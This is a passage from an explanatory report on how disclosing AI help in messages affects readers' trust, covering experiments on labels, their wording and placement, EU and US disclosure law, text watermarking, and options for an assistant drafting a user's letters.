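In the first experiment, the site seemed to supply the AI to everyone, so participants could infer nothing about a particular host from its use. In the mixed setting, using it looked like the host's own choice, and some participants resented it. One wrote that a generated profile made them "question what else they'll be lazy about".

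The open-science organisation FORRT lists one replication of the study and describes the outcome as mixed. But the sentence it quotes from the replication is about accuracy, which the Airbnb experiments did not measure, so the entry may belong to another study.

### A short video makes people doubt the next message

The Airbnb participants knew from the start that some profiles might be machine-written. In *The sequential replicant effect in interpersonal sincerity* (Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication, October 2026), Cao and Li tested whether a more general awareness of AI carries over to a message with no sign of AI. Lee (2026) describes their two preregistered experiments in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on AI-written apologies.

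In the first, 546 people played an instructor on an education platform who receives an apology from a student. In the second, 561 people played a teacher who receives a thank-you letter. Most participants were Chinese students aged 18 to 24. The message carried a clear cue that AI had been involved, an ambiguous cue or no cue.

Participants found the message less sincere when it carried a cue, and a clear cue did more damage than an ambiguous one. The effect size, partial eta squared, was 0.138 for the apology and 0.089 for the thanks. This is the share of the variation in ratings that the cue explains, leaving aside what other factors in the analysis explain. If three groups of equal size saw the three versions, and the ambiguous cue fell halfway between the others, we can convert it into the *d* used for other studies:

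*d*(clear cue against no cue) = √6 × √[η² ÷ (1 − η²)]

That gives about 0.98 for the apology and 0.77 for the thanks. American readers in Khadpe and colleagues' study also penalised AI help more in an apology than in a thank-you message.

Some participants first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation. They were then more suspicious of the next message they read, even though nothing in it suggested AI use. This suspicion led them to rate the message as less sincere and, in the thank-you experiment, made them less willing to return the kindness.

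However, the effect sizes above are for the cues. Lee gives none for this carry-over, so it could be much smaller. The video also differs from a personal discovery. Someone who finds out that a friend's apology came from a chatbot has a particular reason to doubt that friend, and perhaps less reason to doubt anyone else. Cao and Li's result is about suspicion of messages in general, among young people playing a role, and nobody knows how long that suspicion lasts.

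This result may also change how we interpret the British experiment on universal basic income, in which a short note about generative AI weakened the effect of a ChatGPT label. The researchers suggested that the note made AI seem normal, but the gap between the labelled and unlabelled versions of the article would also have narrowed if the note made readers doubt the unlabelled one.

General familiarity with AI does not seem to have the same effect as the video, since Zhu and Molnar's heavy users were no more suspicious than anyone else. Suspicion may depend on whether readers have AI in mind while reading. If so, it would be strong just after a discovery and weaker later.

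### Accusations in book reviews

Online reviews record suspicions that no researcher prompted. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the independent researcher Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia hand-checked every review it rated as suspicious.

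The model flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%. It flagged 13 of the 37 reviews of books on generative AI, all of them about the same three titles. Among the other categories, the share was highest for gardening (5.7%) and computer security (5.4%) and lowest for American history (0.8%). These are shares of the most prominent critical reviews, so they don't estimate how many readers suspect AI.

Two of the flagged reviews turned out not to mention AI authorship. The main grounds in the other 36 were:

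- a prose style that sounded like a chatbot's (8)
- shallow or generic content (7)
- no grounds at all (7)
- poor writing (4)
- visible traces of AI, such as generated pictures (4)
- an author who did not seem to exist (3)
- factual errors (2)
- a style unlike the author's earlier work (1)

Only the seven reviewers who pointed to visible traces or a missing author had evidence beyond the quality of the writing. The four who complained of poor writing made the same mistake as participants in the 2022 detection experiments, who took grammatical errors as a sign of machine writing. Russell's expert readers instead looked for error-free grammar, since language models rarely make such errors.

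A book's subject seems to affect accusations of AI use much as the video did. Dibia compared reviews that made the same strong complaint about shallow content. Reviewers also blamed AI in 13.0% of these when the book was about AI, 7.0% when it was about another technical subject and 4.4% when it was not technical. But books about AI may also contain more AI-written text, and self-published books, which have no editor to keep such text out, drew more suspicion than others. We can't tell from the reviews how much of the difference comes from the subject and how much from the text itself.

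Among critical reviews, 68% of those that blamed AI gave one star, compared with 50% of the rest. Suspicion may not have lowered these ratings, because a reader who already dislikes a book may call it "AI-generated" as an insult. The books showed little visible damage overall. The most accused title averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 ratings, although 9 of its 18 critical reviews in the sample called it machine-written. Books with at least one accusation had a median sales rank of 5.5 in their category, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference within chance. The sample included only bestsellers, however, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had ruined.

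### What suspicion costs honest writers

People had written all the host profiles in the Airbnb experiments, so any suspicion of AI was mistaken. When participants guessed authorship before rating hosts, average trust scores were 78.3 for hosts whose profiles seemed "definitely human-written" and 61.7 for those whose profiles seemed "definitely AI-generated". Trust was about as low when participants leaned only slightly towards AI as when they were certain.

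At least 2 of the book reviewers' 36 accusations of AI writing were also false, because the books were published in 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT. The true number is probably higher, since a publication date can't disprove most false accusations. Another reviewer thought a security guide was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language", so people writing in a second language may be among those harmed by this suspicion.

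A rough calculation shows how often such accusations could be wrong. In the study by Russell and colleagues, readers without much experience of AI writing caught 57% of the AI articles and mistook more than half of the human ones for AI. If such a reader judged 100 messages, 20 of them written by AI, they would correctly flag about 11 and wrongly flag at least 40, so nearly four out of five accusations would be false. If AI wrote 50 of the 100, a little under half would be false. Ordinary readers don't examine every message for signs of AI, but one who starts to do so after a bad experience will mostly accuse the wrong people until AI writing is very common.

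Suspicion and actual use can have opposite effects. PsyPost's *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* describes two experiments in which people held live text conversations through an app that offered some of them "smart replies", short answers suggested by software. According to *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, people judged a partner more negatively if they suspected the partner of using these replies. But the more a partner actually used them, the more cooperative and friendly the partner seemed (*p* = 0.018 and 0.007), and the more positive the other person's own messages became. Someone wrongly suspected of using smart replies would therefore be judged more negatively without benefiting from their use.

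Readers may also be quick to suspect others of using AI. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that people expect others to use AI writing tools more than they would themselves. But Zhu and Molnar's participants underestimated how many people used chatbots for messages. Both results can be true, because the first compares participants' expectations of others with what they say they would do themselves, and the second with what participants had actually done.

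Some people now judge authorship regularly. In *The rise of AI suspicion*, De Vos (2026) interviews the computer scientist Jaron Mink, whose team analysed over 13,000 posts and about 222,000 comments from two Reddit forums where members try to work out whether images, videos and texts are AI-made. De Vos also describes a dispute in publishing over detection software, including an analysis that estimated a viral romance novel was 60% AI-written, and notes the risk of false positives.

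Hale (2026) reports in *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* that professional content creators worry about sounding like AI. Lee expects people to prove their sincerity through memories that only they and the recipient share, slightly clumsy wording, a phone call or a visit, because a polished message may itself arouse suspicion.

Avoiding suspicious phrases is a poor defence against being suspected of using AI, because a chatbot can drop the same phrases on request. It also means giving up words the writer likes. The 2022 experiments showed that AI text can seem more human than text a person wrote if it fits readers' mistaken rules for spotting AI. Shared memories are harder to fake, unless the sender types them into the chatbot.

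### Whether the penalty will fade

If everybody writes with AI, using it will no longer distinguish one sender from another. The best evidence that the trust penalty would then disappear is the first Airbnb experiment, in which hosts lost no trust when participants thought every profile was machine-written.

But the profiles were still useful to readers. Hosts whose profiles earlier raters had trusted averaged 75.4 and the others 57.8, because the text still held facts about the person and the home. A thank-you letter holds few facts. If every friend sends an equally warm machine-written one, readers may stop resenting the practice and also stop learning anything from the letters. The ratings would then no longer show a penalty, but people who write their own letters would no longer get credit for it.

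Nobody seems to have measured the penalty with the same materials over several years. The closest study is Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, which Dolan describes, but it came only seven months after the first and used different messages.

Comparing separate studies doesn't show a decline either. In the 2019 Airbnb experiment, labels in the mixed setting changed the gap by about 0.26 standard deviations. In the experiment by Sahebi and colleagues, published in 2026, the sender of a wholly AI-written email was rated about 1.1 standard deviations less trustworthy than a sender who wrote the email without AI. We can't conclude that the penalty has quadrupled, because participants in the newer study read a personal opinion from a colleague instead of comparing profiles. But the penalty clearly still exists after years of chatbot use.

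Acceptance may also grow faster for some messages than for others. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) describes more people using chatbots for emails and mundane tasks but treats their use in personal messages as an open question. The average penalty across all kinds of writing could therefore fall while the penalty for a machine-written apology stayed the same.

The Airbnb experiment would be worth repeating, because the researchers published their data, code and profiles. A new version could also vary the share of AI-written profiles that participants expect, since the original told them only that "some" were AI-written. If the penalty depends on AI use being unusual, it should be large when participants hear that one host in ten uses AI and small when they hear that nine in ten do. Running the same comparison with thank-you letters would show whether the penalty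 for personal messages also shrinks when participants expect AI use to be common.

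## How the wording and placement of a disclosure matter

In most experiments so far, readers learned about the AI from one short phrase. A real sender has more choices, such as where to put the notice, whether to call the AI an author or an editor, and how much to explain about the people who worked on the text. Most research on these choices comes from journalism, where readers mainly want accurate information, so the findings may not apply as well to letters between friends.

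### Whether readers see the notice

Many readers overlook a notice even when it is clearly visible. In *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026), 774 German adults read a short text, written by ChatGPT and checked by a nutritional scientist, about diets, supplements or snacks. For half of them, the text carried the note "This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

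The note made no significant difference to how trustworthy, interesting or understandable people found the text. But only about 42% of people shown the note remembered that the text had named a source, and 15% of those did not identify the source as ChatGPT or AI. So only about 35% of people shown the note knew that an AI had written the text.

If a note affects only the people who notice it, the difference between the two halves shrinks in proportion:

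measured difference = share who notice × effect on those who notice

With about 390 people in each half, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2. If 42% noticed the note, that effect corresponds to a *d* of nearly 0.5 among those who noticed, so the researchers could easily have missed smaller effects. People who noticed the note were somewhat less willing to share the text than people who overlooked it, but they also tended to have more education and to know more about nutrition, which may explain the difference.

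The participants also drafted a WhatsApp message summarising the text for a friend. Only 17 of the 569 people who wrote one mentioned AI. Even if all 17 had been shown the note, they would be about 6% of the half who saw it. A disclosure therefore seldom reaches people who hear about a text second-hand.

Readers' failure to notice a disclosure can't explain every null result. Nearly all readers in the policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues believed the AI label, but it did not make the messages less persuasive.

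*How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports tests that Trusting News, which trains journalists to earn their audiences' trust, ran with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota. In one test, 2,008 Americans saw real articles from Swiss Info and USA TODAY with a notice that AI had translated or summarised the story. More than 80% noticed it in the sidebar or at the bottom of the article. When readers had to hover over a label to see it, 44% noticed it on average, and only 26% did on the translated story.

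Trusting News suggests that a notice readers must click to open may be a "happy medium", because it gives the information without raising fears about AI. But if it preserves trust because most people never open it, it informs few readers. A reader who misses it and learns about the AI later is in much the same position as the participants who found out late about the CDC's posts, although the sender can point to the icon.

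The figure for the bottom of the page probably also overstates how well that position works, because people paid to answer questions about an article have more reason to finish it than ordinary readers do. Readers who do finish see the notice only after reading the text, so placing it there is a mild form of late disclosure, though nothing is concealed.

### "Generated", "edited" and "influenced"

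The CDC's health posts lost slightly more credibility when Long and colleagues labelled them "edited by AI" than when they labelled them "generated by AI", but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.51).

The study was unlikely to find a benefit for "edited", however, because the labels lowered scores by only 0.18 points. With about 300 people in each group, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.19 points, so they would probably have missed the effect even if "edited" had halved the penalty.

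A newer experiment found that wording made a much larger difference. In *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (Merle, Schneider and Krueger, 2026), 415 Americans read a short piece about a fashion trend, from either Reuters or a marketing company's blog. A label by the headline described it as AI-generated, AI-assisted or AI-influenced, and a footnote explained the term. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the message's credibility at 3.85 when the label said "generated", 4.41 when it said "assisted" and 5.03 when it said "influenced".

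As in the CDC study, the label did not significantly change the publisher's credibility, which depended on whether the publisher was Reuters (5.21) or the blog (4.61). According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, readers' AI literacy mattered less than the researchers had expected.

Everyone in the study saw some AI label, so we don't know whether "influenced" lowers scores compared with no label. The researchers excluded 53 people who could not identify the label afterwards, so the results describe attentive readers. The difference in scores between wordings would be smaller in ordinary use, where many people miss the label.

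*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling headlines as false.

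In the second experiment, some participants also read a definition of "AI-generated". The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* describes definitions ranging from a weak one, in which AI only improved clarity and style, to a strong one, in which it chose the topic and wrote the whole article. People were sceptical if they read the strong definition or none at all. Without a definition, then, readers seem to assume that an AI did everything without human supervision.

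These three results are consistent if readers respond to how they think the text was produced, and the label matters only to the extent that it changes that belief. A definition can change it completely, and a word with an explanatory footnote may change it a good deal. One verb in an Instagram caption may not change it, especially if readers take "edited" to be a polite word for "written".

Some readers do interpret mild wording that way. PsyPost's *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* reports that when a byline mentioned AI assistance, some readers thought a human had written the article, some imagined a collaboration, and the more media-literate readers were more likely to believe that AI had done most of the writing. Researchers could test whether this explains the difference between the CDC and fashion-story results by asking readers after each label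 how much of the text they think the AI wrote.

Research on images also suggests that the verb in a label matters little. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labelled misleading pictures on social media as "generated using artificial intelligence" or as "edited or digitally altered". The labels lowered the image's credibility by almost the same amount, 0.23 and 0.24 standard deviations. A warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief in the post's claim further, but that warning is about truth rather than who made the picture.

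All of these experiments compare identical texts, so they don't capture any improvement AI editing might make to the text itself. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate research paper abstracts. The raters preferred abstracts written by a person and then edited by a language model to abstracts written by either alone. A sender who discloses such editing may lose some credibility because of the label but gain some because the prose is clearer.

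### Explaining what people did

Trusting News tested longer explanations in another experiment, with 3,995 people and stories from an invented news organisation. One group saw a label stating only that the newsroom had used AI. A second group's label also explained how it had used AI, a third group's added a mention of human review, and a fourth group's added the reason for using AI. A fifth group saw no label, and a sixth saw a label stating that the newsroom had not used AI.

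Readers were more confident in the organisation, and more comfortable with the label, when they were given more information. But their confidence was highest when there was no label or when the label said no AI was used. Explaining human review therefore restores only part of the confidence lost by disclosing AI use.

People were also more likely to notice the longer labels. If the averages include readers who missed the label, they understate the harm of a bare mention of AI, because fewer people saw it. The explanation could then help more than the comparison suggests.

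The explanation helped only some readers. People who trusted the news in general, or knew a lot about how journalists work, reacted worst to a bare AI label and gained most from the added detail. People who distrusted the news had little confidence in the organisation whichever label they saw. A sentence about human checking is therefore worth adding if the sender has a good reputation, but it won't win over an audience that was already suspicious.

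The kind of work the AI did mattered less predictably. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analyzed documents lowered trust slightly but significantly. Disclosing an AI-written first draft did not lower trust significantly, although drafting gives AI a larger role. In the placement experiment, disclosing AI translation made virtually no difference. Those articles came from known publishers and their notices linked to an AI policy, so we can't attribute the result to translation alone.

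Trusting News also surveyed the audiences of ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland, which added their own disclosures to real stories. Most of the disclosures mentioned that a journalist had reviewed the text. Even so, 42% of respondents said they were less likely to trust the story, and 30% said more likely. About 47% felt positive about the information in the label and 32% negative, so some people seem to have appreciated the disclosure and trusted the story less because of it.

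These respondents chose to answer a survey about AI, and 80% had a university degree, so they don't represent the public. They also estimated the effect on themselves, which people do badly. For example, the participants who saw a social media post misjudged their own reaction to it.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), a small laboratory study, found that a detailed disclosure can reduce trust. Participants read short news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a paragraph that listed the AI's tasks, stated that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Trust in lifestyle articles, on a scale up to 15, averaged 9.94 without a disclosure, 10.16 with one line and 9.18 with the paragraph. Trust in political articles hardly changed.

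After each session, participants also decided whether to subscribe to the fictional outlet. They chose to subscribe in 50% of sessions without a disclosure, 44% with the one-line disclosure (14 of 32) and 28% with the paragraph-long one (10 of 36). The study had 34 participants. Everyone read the articles without a disclosure first, so tiredness or growing awareness of the study's purpose may have affected the later sessions.

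The two studies' results differ partly because a long disclosure both reassures readers that a person was in charge and tells them how much the machine did. The disclosure paragraph for heavily generated articles credited the AI with "initial story development, writing, and factual synthesis", which is more alarming than what most readers would have imagined from one line. Trusting News separated these parts and had over a hundred times as many participants, so it is better evidence on whether a statement about human review helps.

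Of the 34 participants, 22 preferred the detailed paragraph and 11 the single line. Eight of those 11 suggested a short notice with more behind a link, which would meet both preferences as long as the notice is visible and contains the essential fact. However, Prajod and colleagues put their notice at the top of the page and told participants to read it, and six of the original 40 still missed it in at least one session.

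The reason a sender gives for using AI may matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Lu in which a news organisation explained its use of generated images. Readers responded better when the organisation said it was protecting people's privacy than when it said it was saving money. In a personal letter, "I was short of time" might also be received badly, since it confirms the reader's suspicion that the sender didn't think the message was worth the effort.

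### Marked sentences and visible prompts

A sender could also mark the sentences that AI wrote. Nakano and colleagues highlighted such sentences for their Japanese readers, but no group saw the percentage without the highlighting, so the effect of marking is unknown. In a letter like Alex's, marks would show whether the sender wrote the line about the drive to the hospital and the phrase "my rock."

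Marks on AI-written sentences can show who chose the words, but not who had the idea. If a sender gives the AI rough notes about a memory and it turns them into a sentence, that sentence would carry the same mark as one the AI invented.

Showing the prompt would let readers judge how much the sender contributed, which they can't tell from a simple AI label. A sender who typed "Write a warm thank-you email to a friend who drove me to hospital" supplied almost nothing, while one who typed a page of memories and second thoughts put in real effort. A visible prompt should therefore help a thoughtful sender and harm a careless one. It would become less useful if senders started having chatbots write thoughtful prompts for them.

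The closest experiments to showing readers a prompt had mixed results. In the British campaign study, showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect, but those instructions included an order to hide its goal. Toff and Simon found that readers trusted news articles labelled as AI-generated less, but did not consider them less accurate or fair. Listing an article's sources reduced this loss of trust. Like a prompt, a list of sources shows readers the material the AI worked from, and it also lets them check the result.

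### Stories and poems

The largest attempt to find a better way to frame AI authorship failed. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes 16 experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans with 27,491 participants. Participants read poems and stories, mostly by ChatGPT, and believed that either an AI or a person had written them. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when readers believed the author was an AI, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, which dates the experiments to between March 2023 and June 2024.

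The researchers tried to shrink this penalty in several ways:

- Five experiments varied the text, comparing first-person with third-person narration, poetry with prose, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots.
- One asked 3,590 people to judge the writing either as art or by objective qualities such as coherence.
- Five tried to improve the AI's image with articles about its abilities, or by giving it a name and a gender.
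- Three presented the text as the work of a person who used AI as a tool.

In two more experiments, learning about the AI made readers' judgments more negative rather than leaving them with mixed feelings. No variation reliably reduced the penalty, though a few looked promising at first. In one experiment, for example, creativity and enjoyment ratings fell less for stories about aliens than for stories about humans. Readers judged work by a person using an AI tool as harshly as work by the AI alone.

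That last result seems to contradict the headline experiments, where describing a limited role for AI removed the penalty, but the roles were different. When AI only improves a headline's style, a person still does the reporting, but when AI is used as a tool to write a story, readers can't tell who imagined it. Readers also want different things from news and stories. A human editor can restore their confidence in a fact, but readers who value a story as another person's expression gain little from knowing that a person supervised it.

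The abstract of *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, the paper on the 16 experiments, supports this explanation by attributing the lower ratings to a loss of perceived authenticity. In this respect, condolences and love letters are more like stories than headlines, so carefully describing the AI's role will probably help them less than it helps a news report.

A disclosure can lower readers' ratings without changing their behaviour. Abel gave 654 people a short story labelled as either human or AI-generated. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

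### "Human-written" labels

Labeling a message as written without AI may do little to raise trust in it. In the CDC study, posts with a badge denying AI use scored only 0.07 points higher for credibility than posts with no label, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). Trusting News likewise found that readers' confidence was highest when a label said "no AI used" or when there was no label.

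A label saying that a person wrote a text can help only with readers who already wonder whether a machine did, such as those who knew that Alex might have used a chatbot. As more readers become suspicious, the label becomes more valuable, and writers are more tempted to put it on machine-written text.

Suppose readers know that half of the messages in some setting are machine-written, and that 80% of people who write their own messages label them "human-written". The table shows how likely a labeled message is to be human-written, calculated with Bayes' rule, for different shares of AI users who falsely use the label.

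| AI users who attach the label | Chance that a labelled message is human | Chance that an unlabelled message is human |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 17% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the label has no value because AI users attach it as often as everyone else, which leaves readers with their original guess. The first row shows a drawback of a reliable label. Honest writers who don't use it look like AI users, so everyone is under pressure to adopt it.

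*Is This Book AI-Generated?* points out that any book on Amazon can attract suspicion because buyers cannot verify where it came from. Technical standards solve part of this problem for pictures. Prajod and colleagues describe one from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which embeds cryptographic data in a file so that others can check its origin and later changes. But anyone can retype a chatbot's paragraph into an email, and the file would then show only that a person typed it.

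The credibility of a label on text depends on the sender's word and on what the sender would lose by lying. A newspaper with a reputation to protect has more to lose than an anonymous seller. The insurer that falsely denied using AI fared worse than the one that admitted it, so a false label is risky, but only if somebody finds out.

### The formats compared

| Format | What the reader learns | Measured effect | Main weakness |
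|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | An AI wrote the text | Lowers the credibility of health posts slightly and the perceived accuracy of headlines | Readers assume that no person was involved |
| "AI-edited", "assisted" or "influenced" | A person had some part in it | No better than "generated" for CDC posts; 0.6 to 1.2 points better for a fashion story | Readers interpret the words differently |
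| Definition of the AI's limited role | What the AI did and didn't do | Removed the penalty for headlines | Takes space, and may not help where readers value personal expression |
| Statement that a person checked the text | Somebody reviewed the result | More confidence than a bare AI label, less than no label | Does little for distrustful readers |
| Marked sentences | Which wording came from the AI | Not measured separately | Doesn't show who had the ideas |
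| Visible prompt | What the sender contributed | Not measured for letters; halved a campaign chatbot's influence | A chatbot can write the prompt too |
| Details that appear on hovering | Nothing, unless the reader finds them | 44% noticed, against more than 80% for a notice at the side or bottom | Most readers miss it |
| "Human-written" or "no AI used" | The sender denies using AI | No better than no label | Anyone can attach it |

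## What an assistant should do when it writes for a user

Neither EU law nor the US state laws on AI messages would have required Alex to tell his friend about the chatbot. These laws mostly require disclosure when a machine communicates with people directly, or when an organisation publishes machine-written text without a proper check. Developers therefore have to decide what an assistant should do about disclosure when it drafts a user's letter.

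### The law in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and three of its duties concern text. The table is based on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts.

| Duty | Who must act | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | The company that provides the chatbot or agent | The AI is obvious, or a person reviews the text and sends it |
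| Put a machine-readable mark in generated text | The company that provides the system | Grammar correction, translation and light polishing |
| Visibly label text that informs the public on matters of public interest | The organisation or professional using the AI | A person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility |

Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their text, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). All three duties now apply in full.

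The visible label applies only to published text. The European Commission does not count messages inside an organisation or private correspondence, even for work, as published. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the labelling duty. Alex's email would therefore need no label, and neither would AI-written congratulations from a European manager to a team.

A health agency's public post about antibiotics does count, because public health is a matter of public interest. The agency can still leave out the label if someone who knows the subject has checked the substance, including the facts, and a person or body takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Checking the spelling isn't enough, and the exemption no longer applies if AI rewrites the text after approval. A European agency could therefore lawfully do what the news reports in the CDC experiment described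 if an official had checked the posts properly. The experiment suggests that the agency would still lose trust if people found out.

The rule is stricter for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. An agent that manages correspondence or makes bookings must disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. One of the Commission's examples is an email with an AI label at the top. A notice in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. The agent must also disclose what it is if asked.

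This duty doesn't apply if a person properly reviews the text and sends it as the recipient's main correspondent, but having the option to review it isn't enough. Koko's volunteers, who could edit or reject each draft, would probably have qualified as reviewers. The AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView would probably have had to identify themselves, although a researcher screened their replies for harmful content. They might still have been exempt, because the Act excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research.

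Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### American state laws

The closest American equivalent for messages is California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025 (BCLP, *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*). If a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. In an email, the disclaimer goes at the beginning (Fox Rothschild, *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities*, 2024). The message needs neither if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it.

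California and New Jersey prohibit knowingly using a bot to deceive consumers in online sales, and California's law also covers attempts to influence elections (Cooley, *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads*, 2025). *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers AI companions but not productivity tools (National Law Review, *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026). A California bill, AB 410, proposed a disclosure duty for anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously with another person (MultiState, *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*). It would not have covered a person who reads an AI's draft and sends it.

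Both the EU and California exempt text that a person has reviewed. That makes sense for facts, since a doctor who reads a message about test results can catch a mistake. Review helps less with a thank-you letter, because Alex's friend wouldn't feel much better on hearing that Alex had proofread what the chatbot wrote.

### What developers tell their models, and what they hide in the text

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Since OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026, its foundation has been faithfulness to human intent, and its other values include honesty and transparency. The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution for Claude apply to what Claude itself sincerely asserts, so writing a persuasive essay at a user's request doesn't count as lying. Under the constitution, Claude also shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or deceive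 third parties on a user's behalf.

Alex's email is a hard case under either document. The thanks are Alex's own assertion, and nothing in the email is false. But his friend will probably assume that Alex wrote it, and the assistant's developers know that most readers would assume the same.

Anthropic has also begun to watermark Claude's text to comply with the EU's marking duty. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey" for the weather. Normally a random number determines the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the preceding few words now determine it. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it and estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved.

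The evidence gets stronger as the number of free choices grows. Suppose, for simplicity, that the key picks one of two equally good words at certain points in a text. A human writer would match the key at three such points one time in eight, and at 20 points about one time in a million. A long report can therefore give strong evidence, while a two-line apology gives almost none.

The watermark also doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own releases could mark them as AI text. Anthropic answers that proofreading changes so few words that the mark may be undetectable. But a translation carries the mark, because Claude chooses every word. The EU guidelines exempt translation from the marking duty, so a letter that someone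 writes in Spanish and has Claude translate gets a mark that the law doesn't require.

Alex's friend couldn't read the watermark because detection is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational institutions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. But Anthropic plans to widen access, and the mark remains in a copied email. The recipient may be able to trace the message in a few years, so not disclosing AI use is riskier for the sender than it looks at the time.

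Software may also tell readers about the AI without asking the sender. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* shows Google Docs labelling part of a document "This section resembles AI text". The word "resembles" suggests that the label is based on style, so it could also appear on text that a person wrote without AI.

### The user's words and the recipient's interest

The argument for not disclosing an assistant's help is that a person who reads a draft and sends it takes responsibility for it, whoever chose the words. If a supplier promises Friday delivery by email, the customer can hold it to that promise whether or not an assistant drafted the message. Human ghostwriters have long worked on this basis. Couples who repeat traditional wedding vows also mean them, though they didn't write them.

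Wedding guests know that the vows are traditional, and voters know that politicians have speechwriters, but Zhu and Molnar's uninformed readers judged Alex as if he had written the email himself. The comparison with human ghostwriting therefore supports leaving AI help undisclosed only where recipients expect it or don't care about it. This argument will become stronger as people come to expect AI help in the messages they receive.

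The opposing argument is that recipients use messages to make decisions. They decide whether to forgive a colleague or hire an applicant partly on what the message seems to show about its sender, and if it shows less than they think, they may decide badly. Most people also say that they want to know. Sahebi and colleagues at Macquarie University asked their 547 participants how important it is to disclose AI help with writing. The average answer was 5.40 on a scale from 1 to 7, well above the neutral 4 (*d* = 0.96). Among the reasons they gave, 30.5% favoured disclosure, 16.7% made it depend on matters such as the context or the amount of AI, and 8.3% were opposed or indifferent. (The rest were about using AI at all.)

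The same participants trusted JT much less when AI had written his message, and they were less willing to rely on what it said. When asked how likely they were to use the work email's information in forming their own view, they averaged 5.55 if JT had written it alone, 5.46 if AI had helped and 4.23 if AI had done all the writing. Sahebi and colleagues call it the disclosure paradox that people demand disclosure and then punish the sender for it, which encourages others not to disclose.

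The researchers inferred the paradox by comparing general opinions with reactions to JT. They told every participant who had written the text, so the study had no comparison with a sender who didn't disclose this. The two findings are also less contradictory than the name suggests. People may want to know about the AI so that they can take it into account, just as shoppers read ingredient lists to avoid certain foods. But participants wrongly predicted, on average, that disclosure would not lower their view of a text.

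Labels also unfairly burden some writers. A person writing in a second language may need AI to express ideas that are entirely their own, and readers may then take those ideas less seriously. Sahebi and Formosa describe this as a form of epistemic injustice, which unfairly diminishes someone's standing as a source of knowledge. Sahebi and colleagues add that people can exploit this reaction by accusing an opponent, without evidence, of using AI.

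A more specific disclosure, such as "I wrote this in Spanish and translated it with AI", may reduce the burden, since readers sometimes respond better when they know what the AI did. But the writer still has to reveal a difficulty that a fluent colleague can keep private.

These positions differ mainly over what recipients rely on. The customer waiting for a delivery relies on the supplier's promise, which is just as binding whoever wrote the message. Alex's friend relies on the email as a sign of what Alex thinks and feels, so it matters who wrote it.

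### What an assistant could do

| Option | What the recipient learns | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Nothing | The user, who may not have thought about it | The user may not know about the penalty |
| Advise the user while drafting | Whatever the user chooses to tell | The user | Becomes tiresome if repeated |
| Offer an editable disclosure line | How the AI helped, if the line stays | The user | Many users will delete it |
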